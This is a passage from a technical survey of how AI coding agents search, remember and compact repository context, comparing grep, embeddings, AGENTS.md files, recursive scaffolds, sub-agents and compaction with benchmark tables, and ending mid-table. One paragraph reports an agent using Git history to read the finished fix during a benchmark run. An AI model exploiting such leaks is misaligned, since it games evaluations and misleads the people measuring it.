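| GPT-5 | 700 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 47.2 | $0.45 |
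| Devstral 2 | 270 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 40.2 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 31.3 | 52.9 | 36.4 | $0.38 |

The two models with high recall solved more tasks than the two with high precision, so missing needed code seems to hurt more than reading some extra code. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four models and a stronger model may be better at both searching and repairing. But Gemini 2.5 Pro read less than half as many lines as the average task needs, so it stopped searching too soon.

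### Why agents lose code they have already seen

Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. All four models left out needed code that they had opened earlier. The benchmark's measure of this loss was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. The measure relies on the model's own list, so it may count as lost some code that the model used but did not mention.

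An agent may read a function before it knows why the function matters. In the CSV case, it could open the paging helper, overlook the faulty condition and add the missing row in the exporter. That would fix the reported symptom but leave the bug in place for every other caller of the helper. By the time the agent writes its patch, the lines it needs may also be far back in its history, or compaction may have removed them.

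Agents also lose track of what they have read and whether it is still current. In *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built Ledger, a program that records which lines an agent has seen and which files have changed since. Ledger adds a short summary of this record to the prompt. If the agent asks again for text that is unchanged and still visible, Ledger points it to the earlier output instead of rerunning the command.

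On SWE-bench Verified, Ledger raised mini-SWE-agent's resolve rate from 56.2 to 64.2 percent with GPT-5 mini and cut costs by 29 percent. With MiniMax M2.5, the resolve rate rose from 75.8 to 81.0 percent and costs fell by 32 percent. With Codex, Ledger raised the resolve rate by 3.4 points and cut costs by 24 percent. Ledger gives the agent no new way to find code, so these gains come from better use of what the agent has already found and done.

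### The right file and the wrong fix

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) studied the logs of three agents. On SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, with 300 tasks, they reported that the agents had identified the faulty files in 72 to 81 percent of failed runs. Other papers often repeat this figure, but the range on SWE-bench Verified was lower, at 59 to 67 percent. An agent "identified" the faulty files if its final patch edited every file that the project's own fix edited. The study did not measure when the agent found those files, or whether it had read a file and decided not to change it.

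The paper's counts for SWE-bench Verified also make it possible to work out how often the agents succeeded with and without the right files.

| Agent | Failed runs that edited all the right files | Resolve rate when it edited them all | Resolve rate when it missed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63% | 63% | 17% |
| SWE-agent | 59% | 76% | 28% |
| Prometheus | 67% | 64% | 14% |

Finding the right files therefore helps a lot but doesn't guarantee success. The agents edited the right files and still failed in 20 to 30 percent of all runs, more than the 14 to 17 percent in which they missed a file and failed. If they had always edited the right files, and had succeeded as often as in the runs where they did, they would have solved about nine percentage points more tasks. That estimate is probably too high, since bugs in unexpected places tend to be harder to fix.

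One bug in the code checker Pylint shows how this happens. When Pylint searched folders recursively, it ignored the user's list of files to skip. All three agents worked out that the program applied the list too late. OpenHands changed the method that collects files so that it could read the user's settings, and its patch passed. SWE-agent did not make that change, and its first edit made Pylint skip every file. Prometheus kept reading about how the settings worked until it reached a limit, and never wrote a patch.

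Failed runs were 13 to 82 percent longer than successful ones. A final patch does not record how long an agent searched for the fault, so the file figures do not support the inference by Wang and Xu's team that agents spent the extra steps on something else.

The comparison between agents is also weak because, as *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out, the three agents used different language models, so the differences may come from the models instead of the scaffolds. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may fail in other ways. But CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), a small trial on open bugs, reached a similar conclusion. With both retrieval and file search, agents often found the right files but then failed to connect the changes across them or misjudged how far the problem extended.

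### Questions about a repository

An agent with an index answered questions about code much better than one that relied on grep and delegation. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* compared the two on 720 questions about 15 public Python projects. The indexed agent could search by embeddings, list the repository's structure and open files. The other agent planned the work and delegated most of the searching to a subagent, which used grep and similar tools and returned a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and its verdicts agreed with those of a panel of software engineers on 84 percent of a sample.

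| Model | Correct with index | Correct with delegated search | Cost per correct answer with index | Cost per correct answer with delegated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |
| All four | 65.2% | 46.2% | $0.32 | $0.74 |

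Both agents searched repeatedly, so the result doesn't support using a single retrieval step. It also isn't a clean comparison of embeddings and grep, because the agents differed in whether they delegated as well as in their search tools. The handover between planner and searcher caused 42 percent of the delegating agent's failures. In 91 percent of those cases, the agent still answered, usually confidently.

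Those handover failures were 14 percent of all its runs. If all of them had produced correct answers, the agent would have reached about 61 percent, still below the indexed agent's 65 percent. Delegation therefore explains much of the gap but perhaps not all of it, although handovers may have weakened answers that the grader marked as partly correct.

The conditions favoured the index because the code never changed. The indexed agent's lead also narrowed in larger repositories, but the delegating agent did better in only one of the 15 repositories, Django. In the largest, the 861,000-line mathematics library SymPy, the indexed agent still led by 13.7 points on a 100-point quality score.

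### Whether agents need an embedding index

The companies that make coding tools disagree about whether an index is worth building. The eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined find code with grep-like search, file names and syntax parsers, and none retrieves it by embeddings. In jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)* (2025), Colin Flaherty, a former engineer at Augment, says that simple search tools were enough for the company's agent to reach the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

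Augment now sells a semantic index and argues for it with a harder benchmark. Augment Code's *Auggie tops SWE-bench Pro* describes a password-hashing bug in Ansible, a server management tool. Text search easily found the high-level functions, and most agents stopped there, but the fix belonged in a low-level utility. The company says its index found this utility and that rival tools retrieved less useful code across the benchmark's 731 tasks. However, a leaderboard compares whole products, so it cannot show how much the index contributed.

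Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has published the most specific figures in favour of embedding search. Heule, Jia and Jain report that adding it to grep made answers to questions about code 12.5 percent more accurate on average, with gains ranging from 6.5 to 23.5 percent depending on the model. Cursor says in its documentation that the gain is largest in projects with more than 1,000 files.

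The effect on users was much smaller. AI Engineer, on a page about a Cursor talk, reports a trial in which only some users had embedding search. In projects with at least 1,000 files, users kept 2.6 percent more of the agent's code when the agent had embedding search. Without it, users sent 2.2 percent more dissatisfied follow-up messages. Many requests do not need a search by meaning, so the benefit for those that do may be larger than these averages.

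Cursor's agent now relies mainly on grep and reading files, especially with newer models tuned for that kind of search, according to a company reply in a 2026 forum thread, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?* Indexing can also be slow. Stribling writes in *Securely indexing large codebases* that a simple approach can take hours for tens of thousands of files, and that embedding search is unavailable until indexing is at least 80 percent done.

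Xue and colleagues at Ant Group tested why embeddings look better in benchmarks. They used descriptions of 1,265 real code changes in ten Python projects, and scored each search method with NDCG, which measures how high it ranked the files that the change edited. On the descriptions from SWE-bench Verified, embeddings led BM25 by 0.121 when both methods used the same small chunks. When BM25 scored whole files instead, the lead fell to 0.034, which is small enough to be chance.

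The best search method varied by query. BM25 ranked the right file first for "simplify_regexp doesn't replace trailing groups" because the name simplify_regexp is rare. Only the embedding search found the right file for "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero".

Xue and colleagues then had a language model read each description and guess the names, files and error messages the code might contain. With those guesses in the query, BM25 overtook the embedding search by 0.081 on the SWE-bench descriptions, and scored at least as well on the other three sets. The guesses helped the embedding search much less. These public projects may have been in the model's training data, which would make its guesses better than they would be for private code. An agent that searches with grep makes similar guesses, and can check each one against the repository.

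In a further test on 96 tasks, one model worked as an agent using different search tools. The share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about four points between the ordinary shell, BM25, embeddings and an automatic choice between the last two. On 30 of the tasks, changing the model moved that share from 3 to 30 percent. The test would miss a moderate difference between tools, and nobody ran the patches, but the results show no sign that an index is essential. The agent was clearly more likely to edit at least one right file with embeddings when the task description contained few rare words, while BM25 did better when it contained many.

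An earlier version of this test favoured the shell agent because the project's later history was still on disk, and in 8 of 30 runs the agent used Git commands to read the finished fix. After the researchers removed that history, the shell agent's share of exact matches fell from 33 to 13 percent. Any comparison that gives only one of its agents a full shell could have the same leak.

Small models may benefit more from an index, because they are worse at guessing names. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), researchers trained small models to find files with either grep or a semantic search tool. The models using semantic search selected files better at every stage of training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to finish after about two semantic searches, while the grep version needed more. On one benchmark, though, the grep version was better at picking out the right class or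 function.

Embeddings therefore help most when a request describes behaviour without naming any code, as questions often do. Bug reports often include an error message or a function name, and a capable agent can usually start there and find the other relevant code with grep.

### Overview files such as AGENTS.md

Developers can also describe the repository to an agent in AGENTS.md, a text file usually kept in the top folder. It explains the project's layout, commands and conventions, and the agent receives it automatically at the start of each task. More than 60,000 public repositories contain such a file, and several agents have a command that writes one.

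*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The researchers ran four combinations of agent and model on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from 12 less famous projects whose developers had written their own files.

| Overview file | Tasks | Change in resolve rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +20% |
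| Written by a model | 12 less famous projects | −2 points | +23% |

Each of these changes in the resolve rate could be due to chance. The rate was 2.4 points higher with the developers' own files, which could also be due to chance. Those files added about three steps per task and, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the average cost from $1.15 to $1.30.

The files did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed, and the files did not meaningfully reduce that number for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer, partly because it searched for the file and read it again although the text was already in its prompt. Three of the four models included an overview of the code in nearly all the files they wrote, and developers included one in eight of their twelve, so a lack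 of overviews cannot explain the result.

An agent can find most of what a general overview contains by listing the folders. In the CSV case, the overview might list one folder for exporters and another for shared helpers, but the agent would still have to open the exporter to learn that it calls split_pages.

The agents followed the instructions in the files, which explains some of the extra cost. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. When the file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and almost never otherwise.

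*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared giving agents no file, the full file in every prompt, or topic pages they could open as needed. Claude Code passed 53 percent of its runs without a file and 56 percent in each of the other conditions. Codex passed 59 percent without a file, 57 percent with the full file and 53 percent with topic pages. With only 17 tasks from three projects, the experiment would often miss even a large effect, but its results agree with those of the bigger trial.

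Khatri also read the runs that had nearly passed. In one, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. A description of the repository's layout would not have corrected that choice.

The clearest benefit came from a fact that was not obvious from the code. The file for one project warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per task without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.7 times with the topic pages. Its working time fell by about 24 percent. This comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

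## Keeping the repository outside the prompt: programs, sub-agents and summaries

An agent that searches with grep already leaves most of the repository on disk. Other scaffolds do the same with the user's input and the agent's own history. *PRO-LONG* (2026) distinguishes an agent's accessed state, the text in its context at a given call, from its accessible state, which it can reach only through tools. The accessible state can grow to millions of tokens while the accessed state stays small, but the model must keep deciding what to retrieve.

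### A prompt stored as a variable

Zhang and colleagues proposed the recursive language model in 2025. Its scaffold opens a Python session and stores the long input there as a variable, a named piece of text that programs can search and cut. The model receives the question, the length of the text and a short prefix of it, and replies with code. The scaffold runs the code, adds a shortened version of the printed output to the model's history, and prompts the model for more code. The code can also call a function that sends any text to a language model and returns the answer. The loop ends when the model marks a variable or a piece of text as its final answer.

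Suppose that in the invented 60,000-line library, a function called save_table returns an error value when the disk is full, and a programmer wants a list of every caller that ignores it. A run might go like this:

1. The scaffold stores the library, about 2.6 million characters, and gives the model its length and first few lines.
2. The model writes a program that splits the text at the file paths and prints a few of them.
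3. It writes another that searches for "save_table(" and copies out every function containing it, which yields 120 functions of about 30 lines.
4. It then writes a loop that sends ten functions at a time to a smaller model, asks which of them ignore the returned value, and collects the answers. This takes 12 calls and about 40,000 tokens of code.
5. The model prints a few answers to check them, and returns the list.

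The main model may have read only 3,000 tokens, and the smaller one has read 6 percent of the library. The text search finds the calls with little computation, and a model reads only the code that needs judgement. However, the search misses any caller that uses save_table under another name. To catch those, the program could send the whole library to the smaller model in 66 pieces of 10,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 that each call can take about 500,000 characters, so six calls would also cover the library, but each would again have a long input.

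Many agents can delegate tasks to another model, but they have to write out each request themselves, so they delegate only a few. A loop can make thousands of calls from a few lines of code, so it is also easy to overspend. Comparing every pair of the library's 2,000 functions, one pair per call, would take 2 million calls and 1.3 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues had to warn Qwen3-Coder-480B against excessive calls because it otherwise made thousands of them for basic tasks.

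### Results on questions about code

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CodeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about repositories from LongBench v2, with inputs of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. At recursion depth 0, the model can run programs but can't call other models. At depth 1, its programs can call a model, and at depth 2, those calls can open sessions of their own. In the GPT-5 runs, GPT-5 wrote the main programs and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average cost per question. An asterisk means some inputs exceeded the model's limit.

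| Method | GPT-5 | Cost | Qwen3-Coder | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the prompt | 24* | $0.13 | 20* | $0.13 |
| Compaction | 58 | $1.31 | 50 | $1.26 |
| Programs, depth 0 | 58 | $0.18 | 66 | $0.18 |
| Programs, depth 1 | 62 | $0.11 | 56 | $0.92 |
| Programs, depth 2 | 66 | $0.15 | 54 | $1.88 |
| Programs, depth 3 | 58 | $0.15 | 44 | $1.65 |
| OpenCode, input in the prompt | 18* | – | 12* | – |
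| OpenCode, input in a file | 64 | – | 40 | – |

With GPT-5, the open-source coding agent OpenCode scored 18 percent when the text was in the prompt and 64 percent when it was in a file. The same change raised Claude Code's score with Claude Opus 4.1 from 12 to 62 percent and cut its average cost from $2.03 to $1.25. On these questions, an existing agent given the text in a file did about as well as the recursive scaffold.

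The direct prompts scored low partly because GPT-5 accepts only 272,000 input tokens and could not read the longest inputs. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, slightly more than GPT-5's 24 percent, which suggests that many runs produced no answer. If 30 of the 50 inputs had been too long, for example, GPT-5's 12 correct answers would have come from the other 20, a success rate of 60 percent. The gap between 24 and 62 percent is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5 reads long code badly. A model with a million-token window would accept many of the inputs that GPT-5 rejected, so the gap might be much smaller today.

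With GPT-5, compaction scored about as well as the programs but cost roughly ten times as much, because it had to process all of the text. Zhang and colleagues had the very small GPT-5-nano write the summaries to save money. A better model might have kept more useful details, at a higher price.

The cost of the recursive runs varied widely. At depth 2, GPT-5 averaged 15 cents per CodeQA question, with a standard deviation of 30 cents. Across the benchmarks, the median recursive run was cheaper than the median direct call, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average. Unlike with a direct prompt, a team can't predict the price of a question from the length of the repository.

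*You don't need long context* tested the same approach on newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its scaffold stored long inputs outside the prompt and gave the model commands to read parts of them. As in the paper's compaction tests, accuracy fell little or not at all when the context was limited, typically to between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens.

### Whether recursion is what helps

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) repeated the CodeQA test at Apple, running the programs with and without calls to another model.

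| Study | GPT-5 without calls | GPT-5 with calls | Qwen3-Coder without calls | Qwen3-Coder with calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 65.2 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 59.8 |

The effect of the calls changed direction for both models. With 50 questions, each is worth two points, so differences of this size can easily arise by chance, as can the four-point gain from depth 1 to depth 2 in the original study. Neither study shows that recursion helps with questions about code. Running programs alone gave most of the improvement over direct prompting, including the part from avoiding overflow.

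Alizadeh and colleagues got a larger gain by having the model write eight different programs for each question. Their method takes the most common answer and, among the runs that gave it, prefers those with high stated confidence and short reasoning. With this method, GPT-5 reached 74.1 percent on CodeQA without calling another model. The eight runs happen in parallel, so the method takes about as long as one run, but it uses several times as many tokens.

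The evidence for recursion is stronger on tasks where a model must interpret every item. On OOLONG-Pairs, which asks for all pairs of entries that meet a condition, GPT-5 scored 43.9 percent with programs alone, 58.0 percent with recursion to depth 1 and 76.0 percent with recursion to depth 3. OpenCode with the input in a file scored 4.8 percent, and compaction scored 0.1 percent. A program can count words, but to classify a thousand sentences by meaning it has to call a model or fall back on crude keyword rules. The search for callers that ignore an error also requires interpreting each caller. An extra model call adds little when the question is where one setting is defined.

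Alizadeh and colleagues found that on inputs below 131,000 tokens, recursive models often scored lower than the same models with the whole text in their prompts. The recursive models were also less useful for questions about documents and dialogues, which require an overall understanding, than for questions about code and structured data, where a program can follow file names and headings.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found a similar loss on a simple needle test. DeepSeek V3.2 answered all 20 questions correctly when prompted directly, but only 85 percent at recursion depth 1 and 70 percent at depth 2. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. In one failure, the model listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from memory instead of finding the "magic number" hidden in the text. On OOLONG, DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 42.1 percent with recursion,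 but Wang notes that the direct answers had failed because of their format, although the model had found the right results. Kimi K2, which followed the format, fell from 86.6 to 60.0 percent with recursion.

Shallow recursion also has a theoretical limit. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model with a fixed recursion depth can solve no more kinds of problem than one that keeps summarising a single context. Solving more kinds of problem requires a depth that grows with the problem. The theorem concerns only what is possible in principle, so shallow recursion could still improve accuracy or speed.

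### Sub-agents that read widely and report briefly

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for a limited task, with its own context. In the CSV case, the main agent could ask one to find where the last row disappears. The sub-agent might read 100,000 tokens of code and return a 200-token report identifying the paging helper, the faulty condition and the other callers. Without the sub-agent, the 100,000 tokens would stay in the main agent's history. Rereading them in 40 more calls would cost 80 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price for cached reads, and the main agent would need compaction sooner.

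Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes how OpenDev, an open-source agent, does this. Each sub-agent runs the same program as the main agent but starts with an empty history, its own instructions and a restricted list of tools. It can also use a different model. OpenDev doesn't save sub-agents' messages with the session, so if a sub-agent's report leaves out a file name, the main agent has to search again. The paper describes the design and doesn't measure how often this happens, but it was a common problem for the delegating agent in the earlier comparison of repository question answering.

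Separate contexts may also help a model reason. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to solve each subproblem in isolation with models trained on the full record of the work. With enough data, both did well on problems like those in training. On longer problems, the first group stayed accurate, but the accuracy of the full-record models collapsed. They had learned shortcuts from the full record, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer in the training examples. General models have not been trained to work in isolation this way, so ordinary sub-agents may not benefit in the same way.

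Sub-agents suit tasks that involve a lot of reading but produce a short result, such as finding a definition or checking which tests cover a function. They are a poor choice when the next step needs the exact code. The main agent has to open the same files before it can edit them, so the developer pays to have them read twice.

### Compaction by excerpt

Most coding agents compact their context by having a model summarise the history. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFFCOMPACTION*, tested a method that only deletes text. When the context reaches a set limit, a program keeps the task description and the most recent turns in full. In the older turns, it drops every tool result longer than 500 characters, cuts the model's reasoning to 300 characters per turn, and reduces each tool call to its name and main arguments. At the next compaction, it discards these shortened turns instead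 of shortening them again.

In the CSV run, this would remove the 200 lines of exporter code but keep a record that the agent had opened them, so it could open them again. It would also remove the list, about 800 characters long, of places that use split_pages. If the agent had not yet dealt with the monthly statements, it would have to notice that the list was missing and search again.

Nguyen and colleagues compared full histories with histories limited to 32,000, 16,000 and 8,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task for two Chinese open-weight models.

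| Model and benchmark | Full history | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, SWE-bench Verified | 73.9 ($0.19) | 73.3 ($0.18) | 71.9 ($0.17) | 67.6 ($0.18) |
| GLM 5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 71.4 ($0.25) | 68.8 ($0.20) | 69.3 ($0.15) | 65.1 ($0.13) |
| Kimi K2.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.2 ($0.40) | 61.4 ($0.24) | 61.4 ($0.19) | 50.0 ($0.25) |
| GLM 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 49.8 ($0.54) | 53.2 ($0.34) | 54.3 ($0.27) | 44.9 ($0.19) |

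With a limit of 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell by about two points on SWE-bench Verified, and the cost of a Terminal-Bench task fell by half. The higher scores on Terminal-Bench may be due to chance, because repeated runs varied by several points. At 8,000 tokens, both models solved clearly fewer tasks, and Kimi's costs rose again, probably because the agent had to repeat work it had lost.

The paper's figures put a typical run on the two benchmarks at between about 14,000 and 67,000 tokens, so some SWE-bench runs would never have reached the 32,000-token limit, which weakens that result as evidence. KernelBench is a harder test of compaction because a run can exceed a million tokens, as an agent repeatedly rewrites a program for graphics chips to make it faster. Without compaction, Kimi K2.7 usually filled its 256,000-token window after about 100 of the 200 allowed steps, and its programs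 ran 1.30 times as fast as the standard version. With compaction, they ran 2.23 times as fast after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400. A million-token window would have let the uncompacted agent continue for longer, at a higher cost per step.

Deleting text was only slightly better than summarising it in most of these tests. On KernelBench, summarising led to programs 3.47 times as fast and cost slightly less. On SWE-bench Verified with Kimi K2.7, the excerpt method solved 71.3 percent of tasks and summaries 70.3 percent. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench, where Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4 percent with excerpts and 55.5 percent with summaries at 16,000 tokens, and 50.0 and 43.0 percent at 8,000. A sliding window, which drops the oldest turns, did slightly better than either on SWE-bench Verified, but it cost 9 percent more than keeping the full history because each shift invalidates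 the cache.

These tasks favour compaction because the latest version of the program and its tests stay on disk when the conversation about them disappears. *You don't need long context* took this furthest, with a scaffold that allowed at most one action in each context, and performance on long software tasks still did not collapse. The paper also estimates that, for three open-weight models, generating a token costs the company running the model between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

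### What a shortened history can't answer

An agent has to compact its context before it knows what it will need later. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a communication problem. One person has all the data and sends a single message of limited length. Another receives the message, then a question, and must answer from the message alone. The shortest message that keeps errors below a given rate is also the shortest summary for that rate, so existing theorems about such messages apply to compaction.

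Suppose an agent has read 2,048 functions and must later name exactly those that ignore an error. Any combination of functions is possible, so its summary needs at least 2,048 bits, and one yes-or-no mark per function is enough. A method that can only keep excerpts must keep the functions' names. At 11 bits per name, it needs room for 22,528 bits in case all the functions qualify. In principle, therefore, rewriting what the agent has read can produce a much more compact summary than deleting parts of it.

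The 2,048 marks would fit into 256 characters, but they answer only one question. If the programmer then asks which functions write to disk, the summary needs another set of marks, which the agent had no reason to record. A summary that covered a hundred unrelated questions of this kind would need about 6,400 tokens, even in a perfectly efficient encoding that no reader could follow.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context and told the model that it would later have to say whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, it answered 50.5 to 55.5 percent of the questions wrong, no better than guessing, compared with 2 percent when the full list was in its context. The summaries were only about 1,800 characters long and described the list in general terms, noting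 for example that it had many phishing addresses. A summary of that length holds less than one bit per address, so even a perfect encoding would have led to wrong answers on about a quarter of the questions.

The test is close to the worst case for a summary, because knowing one address does little to help predict the others. An agent could avoid the problem by saving the list to a file and searching it. But the test also shows that a model may write a far shorter summary than the task requires, even when told exactly what the summary is for.

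Agents could in theory keep the full history on disk and write a new summary for each question. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 would cost $13 on Claude Fable 5, and that writing the summary alone would take 26 minutes. Most agents therefore build each summary on the previous one, so anything one summary omits is also missing from later ones. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

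Shortening code can break edits, because an edit often has to quote the existing text exactly. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) found that methods that delete individual tokens alter the lines a patch must match. In one example, the model tried to edit a line that did not exist in the file. The paper recommends choosing whole files and, if they are still too long, removing whole lines. An agent that can reopen the file may recover, but only if it notices that the text was altered.

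### When the model decides what to drop

A fixed limit can trigger compaction in the middle of a repair, when the agent still needs the details. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) instead gave seven current models tools to compact their own histories when they chose. The sessions had 35 to 212 user turns and combined programming tasks with planted facts that the model had to recall later.

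Claude Opus 5.5 used the tools well. In the sessions of just over 100 turns, it compacted three or four times, always between tasks, and wrote summaries of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. It solved about as many tasks as Claude Code running the same model, and cost 34 percent less than Claude Code with a 200,000-token window and 49 percent less than Claude Code with default settings. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote much longer summaries. In the 212-turn session, it produced five times as many output tokens as Codex with the same model and cost $26.29, compared with $12.14 for Codex. Claude Haiku 5.5 never summarised its history, so a scaffold that lets the model decide when to summarise still needs an automatic limit as a backup.

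In the comparison of CTXAgent with Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, the agents lost only one planted fact and followed standing instructions in every reply of the 100-turn sessions. But Busch and colleagues cite another study in which side constraints survived compaction only about 17 percent of the time. The kind of instruction may explain part of the difference. A rule to end every reply with a certain line adds a new example to the history each time the agent follows it, while a rule against changing a library's public functions may leave no trace there until the agent breaks it.

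## When a separate selection step still helps

Selecting code before the model reads it may leave out something the task needs. Giving the model the whole repository avoids that risk, but the extra text can make the model less likely to succeed. Selection is more accurate when the extra text would cause more failures than the missing code.

### A break-even rule

Let R be the probability that the selected text contains everything the task needs. Let q(k) be the model's success rate when it has all of that within k tokens, and q(N) its success rate when it reads all N tokens of the repository. If missing code always causes failure, selection succeeds with probability R × q(k). It therefore beats reading everything when

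R > q(N) / q(k).

Suppose a model fixes 80 percent of bugs from a short prompt with all the needed code, none when some of that code is missing, and 50 percent from the whole repository. Selection then improves accuracy only if it finds all the needed code for more than 62.5 percent of the bugs (0.5 / 0.8). If the model fixes 76 percent from the whole repository, that threshold rises to 95 percent. As models get better at reading long inputs, selection has to be more reliable to improve accuracy.

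In measurements by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro fixed 39 percent of bugs at 100,000 tokens and 31 percent at a million, with the needed files always in the prompt. A 100,000-token selection would have had to include every needed file about 79 percent of the time to match the million-token prompt. This assumes the model works the same way on both routes. An agent that can run tests may have a higher q(k) than a model with one attempt, which lowers the requirement.

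Missing code doesn't always cause failure, either. In *Skip the Compressor*, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 8.7 percent of 300 recent bugs from the bug report alone, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 13.0 percent. If m is the success rate when needed code is missing, the requirement becomes

R > (q(N) − m) / (q(k) − m).

In the first example, an m of 10 percent lowers it from 62.5 to 57 percent.

We can test this reasoning with the same study, which compared several ways of selecting code with nearly the same number of tokens for each bug, about 13,800 on average. Given only the files that the real fix changed, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 49.3 percent of the bugs. The predictions in the table use that figure as q(k), 8.7 percent as m and file recall as R. All figures are percentages.

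| Selection method | File recall | Predicted resolve rate | Actual resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names the files, grep adds related passages | 79.0 | 40.8 | 43.7 |
| SweRank, a search model trained on bug reports | 71.7 | 37.8 | 43.0 |
| BM25, chunks | 58.3 | 32.4 | 29.0 |
| Embeddings, chunks | 57.9 | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| BM25, whole files | 49.8 | 28.9 | 34.3 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes single tokens | 78.3 | 40.5 | 30.0 |

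For four of the five methods that leave the code unchanged, the prediction is within six points. The two chunk searches did worse than predicted, probably because file recall counts a file as found even when the prompt contains only a few of its lines. LLMLingua-2 kept as many of the needed files as the best method, but only 17.5 percent of its lines matched the repository exactly, so the loss was in q(k), not R.

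In tests by Wang and colleagues, seven models given keyword-search results scored 71 to 86 percent as high as they did with the exact files. A whole-repository prompt would have to bring a model closer to its exact-file score to be better than the search.

The rule doesn't account for price. On Claude Fable 5.2, reading the 660,000-token library once costs $5.28, while reading ten retrieved pieces costs 5 cents. If reading the whole library raised the success rate by ten percentage points, each additional success would cost about $52, which is a small price for fixing a serious bug but a high one for answering a routine question.

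### Tasks that need several pieces

If a task needs several pieces of code and the search finds each with an independent probability of 0.9, then R is 0.9 raised to the number of pieces. Two pieces give 0.81, four give 0.66, five give 0.59 and ten give 0.35. Since R must exceed 0.625, selection does better than reading the whole repository for up to four pieces and worse for five or more, provided the success rates stay the same.

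A second independent search for each missing piece raises the chance of finding it from 0.9 to 0.99. For ten pieces, this raises R, the probability of finding all of them, from 0.35 to 0.90. A third search raises R to 0.99.

In real searches, finding one piece sometimes makes another more likely to be found. In the CSV bug, the exporter contains the name of the paging helper, so an agent that has found the exporter will almost certainly find the helper too. If all ten pieces are in one file and the search returns whole files, it finds all of them or none, and R is 0.9 instead of the 0.35 it would be if each piece were found independently.

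Dependence can also cap R. Suppose 5 percent of needed pieces have no name, import or call in common with anything the agent has seen. More searching won't find them, so the probability of finding each piece never exceeds 0.95, and R for ten pieces never exceeds 0.60. An agent also has to notice that something is missing before it searches again, and *CONTEXTBENCH* found that even agents running GPT-5 struggle to retrieve the code they need.

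Average recall is an imperfect substitute for R. A recall of 70 percent could mean that the selection was complete for 70 percent of tasks and found nothing relevant for the rest, or that it was incomplete for every task. The rule depends on the share of tasks with a complete selection, which most studies don't report.

### Whole documents against retrieved passages

Most direct comparisons use documents instead of code. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, 2024) tested three models on nine sets of questions. *LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,326 questions about novels, research papers and financial reports. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the LaRA questions and on LongBench v2. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues,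 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on 162 safety questions about three factory machines, with either all three manuals or retrieved passages in the prompt.

| Study and test | Model | Whole text | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
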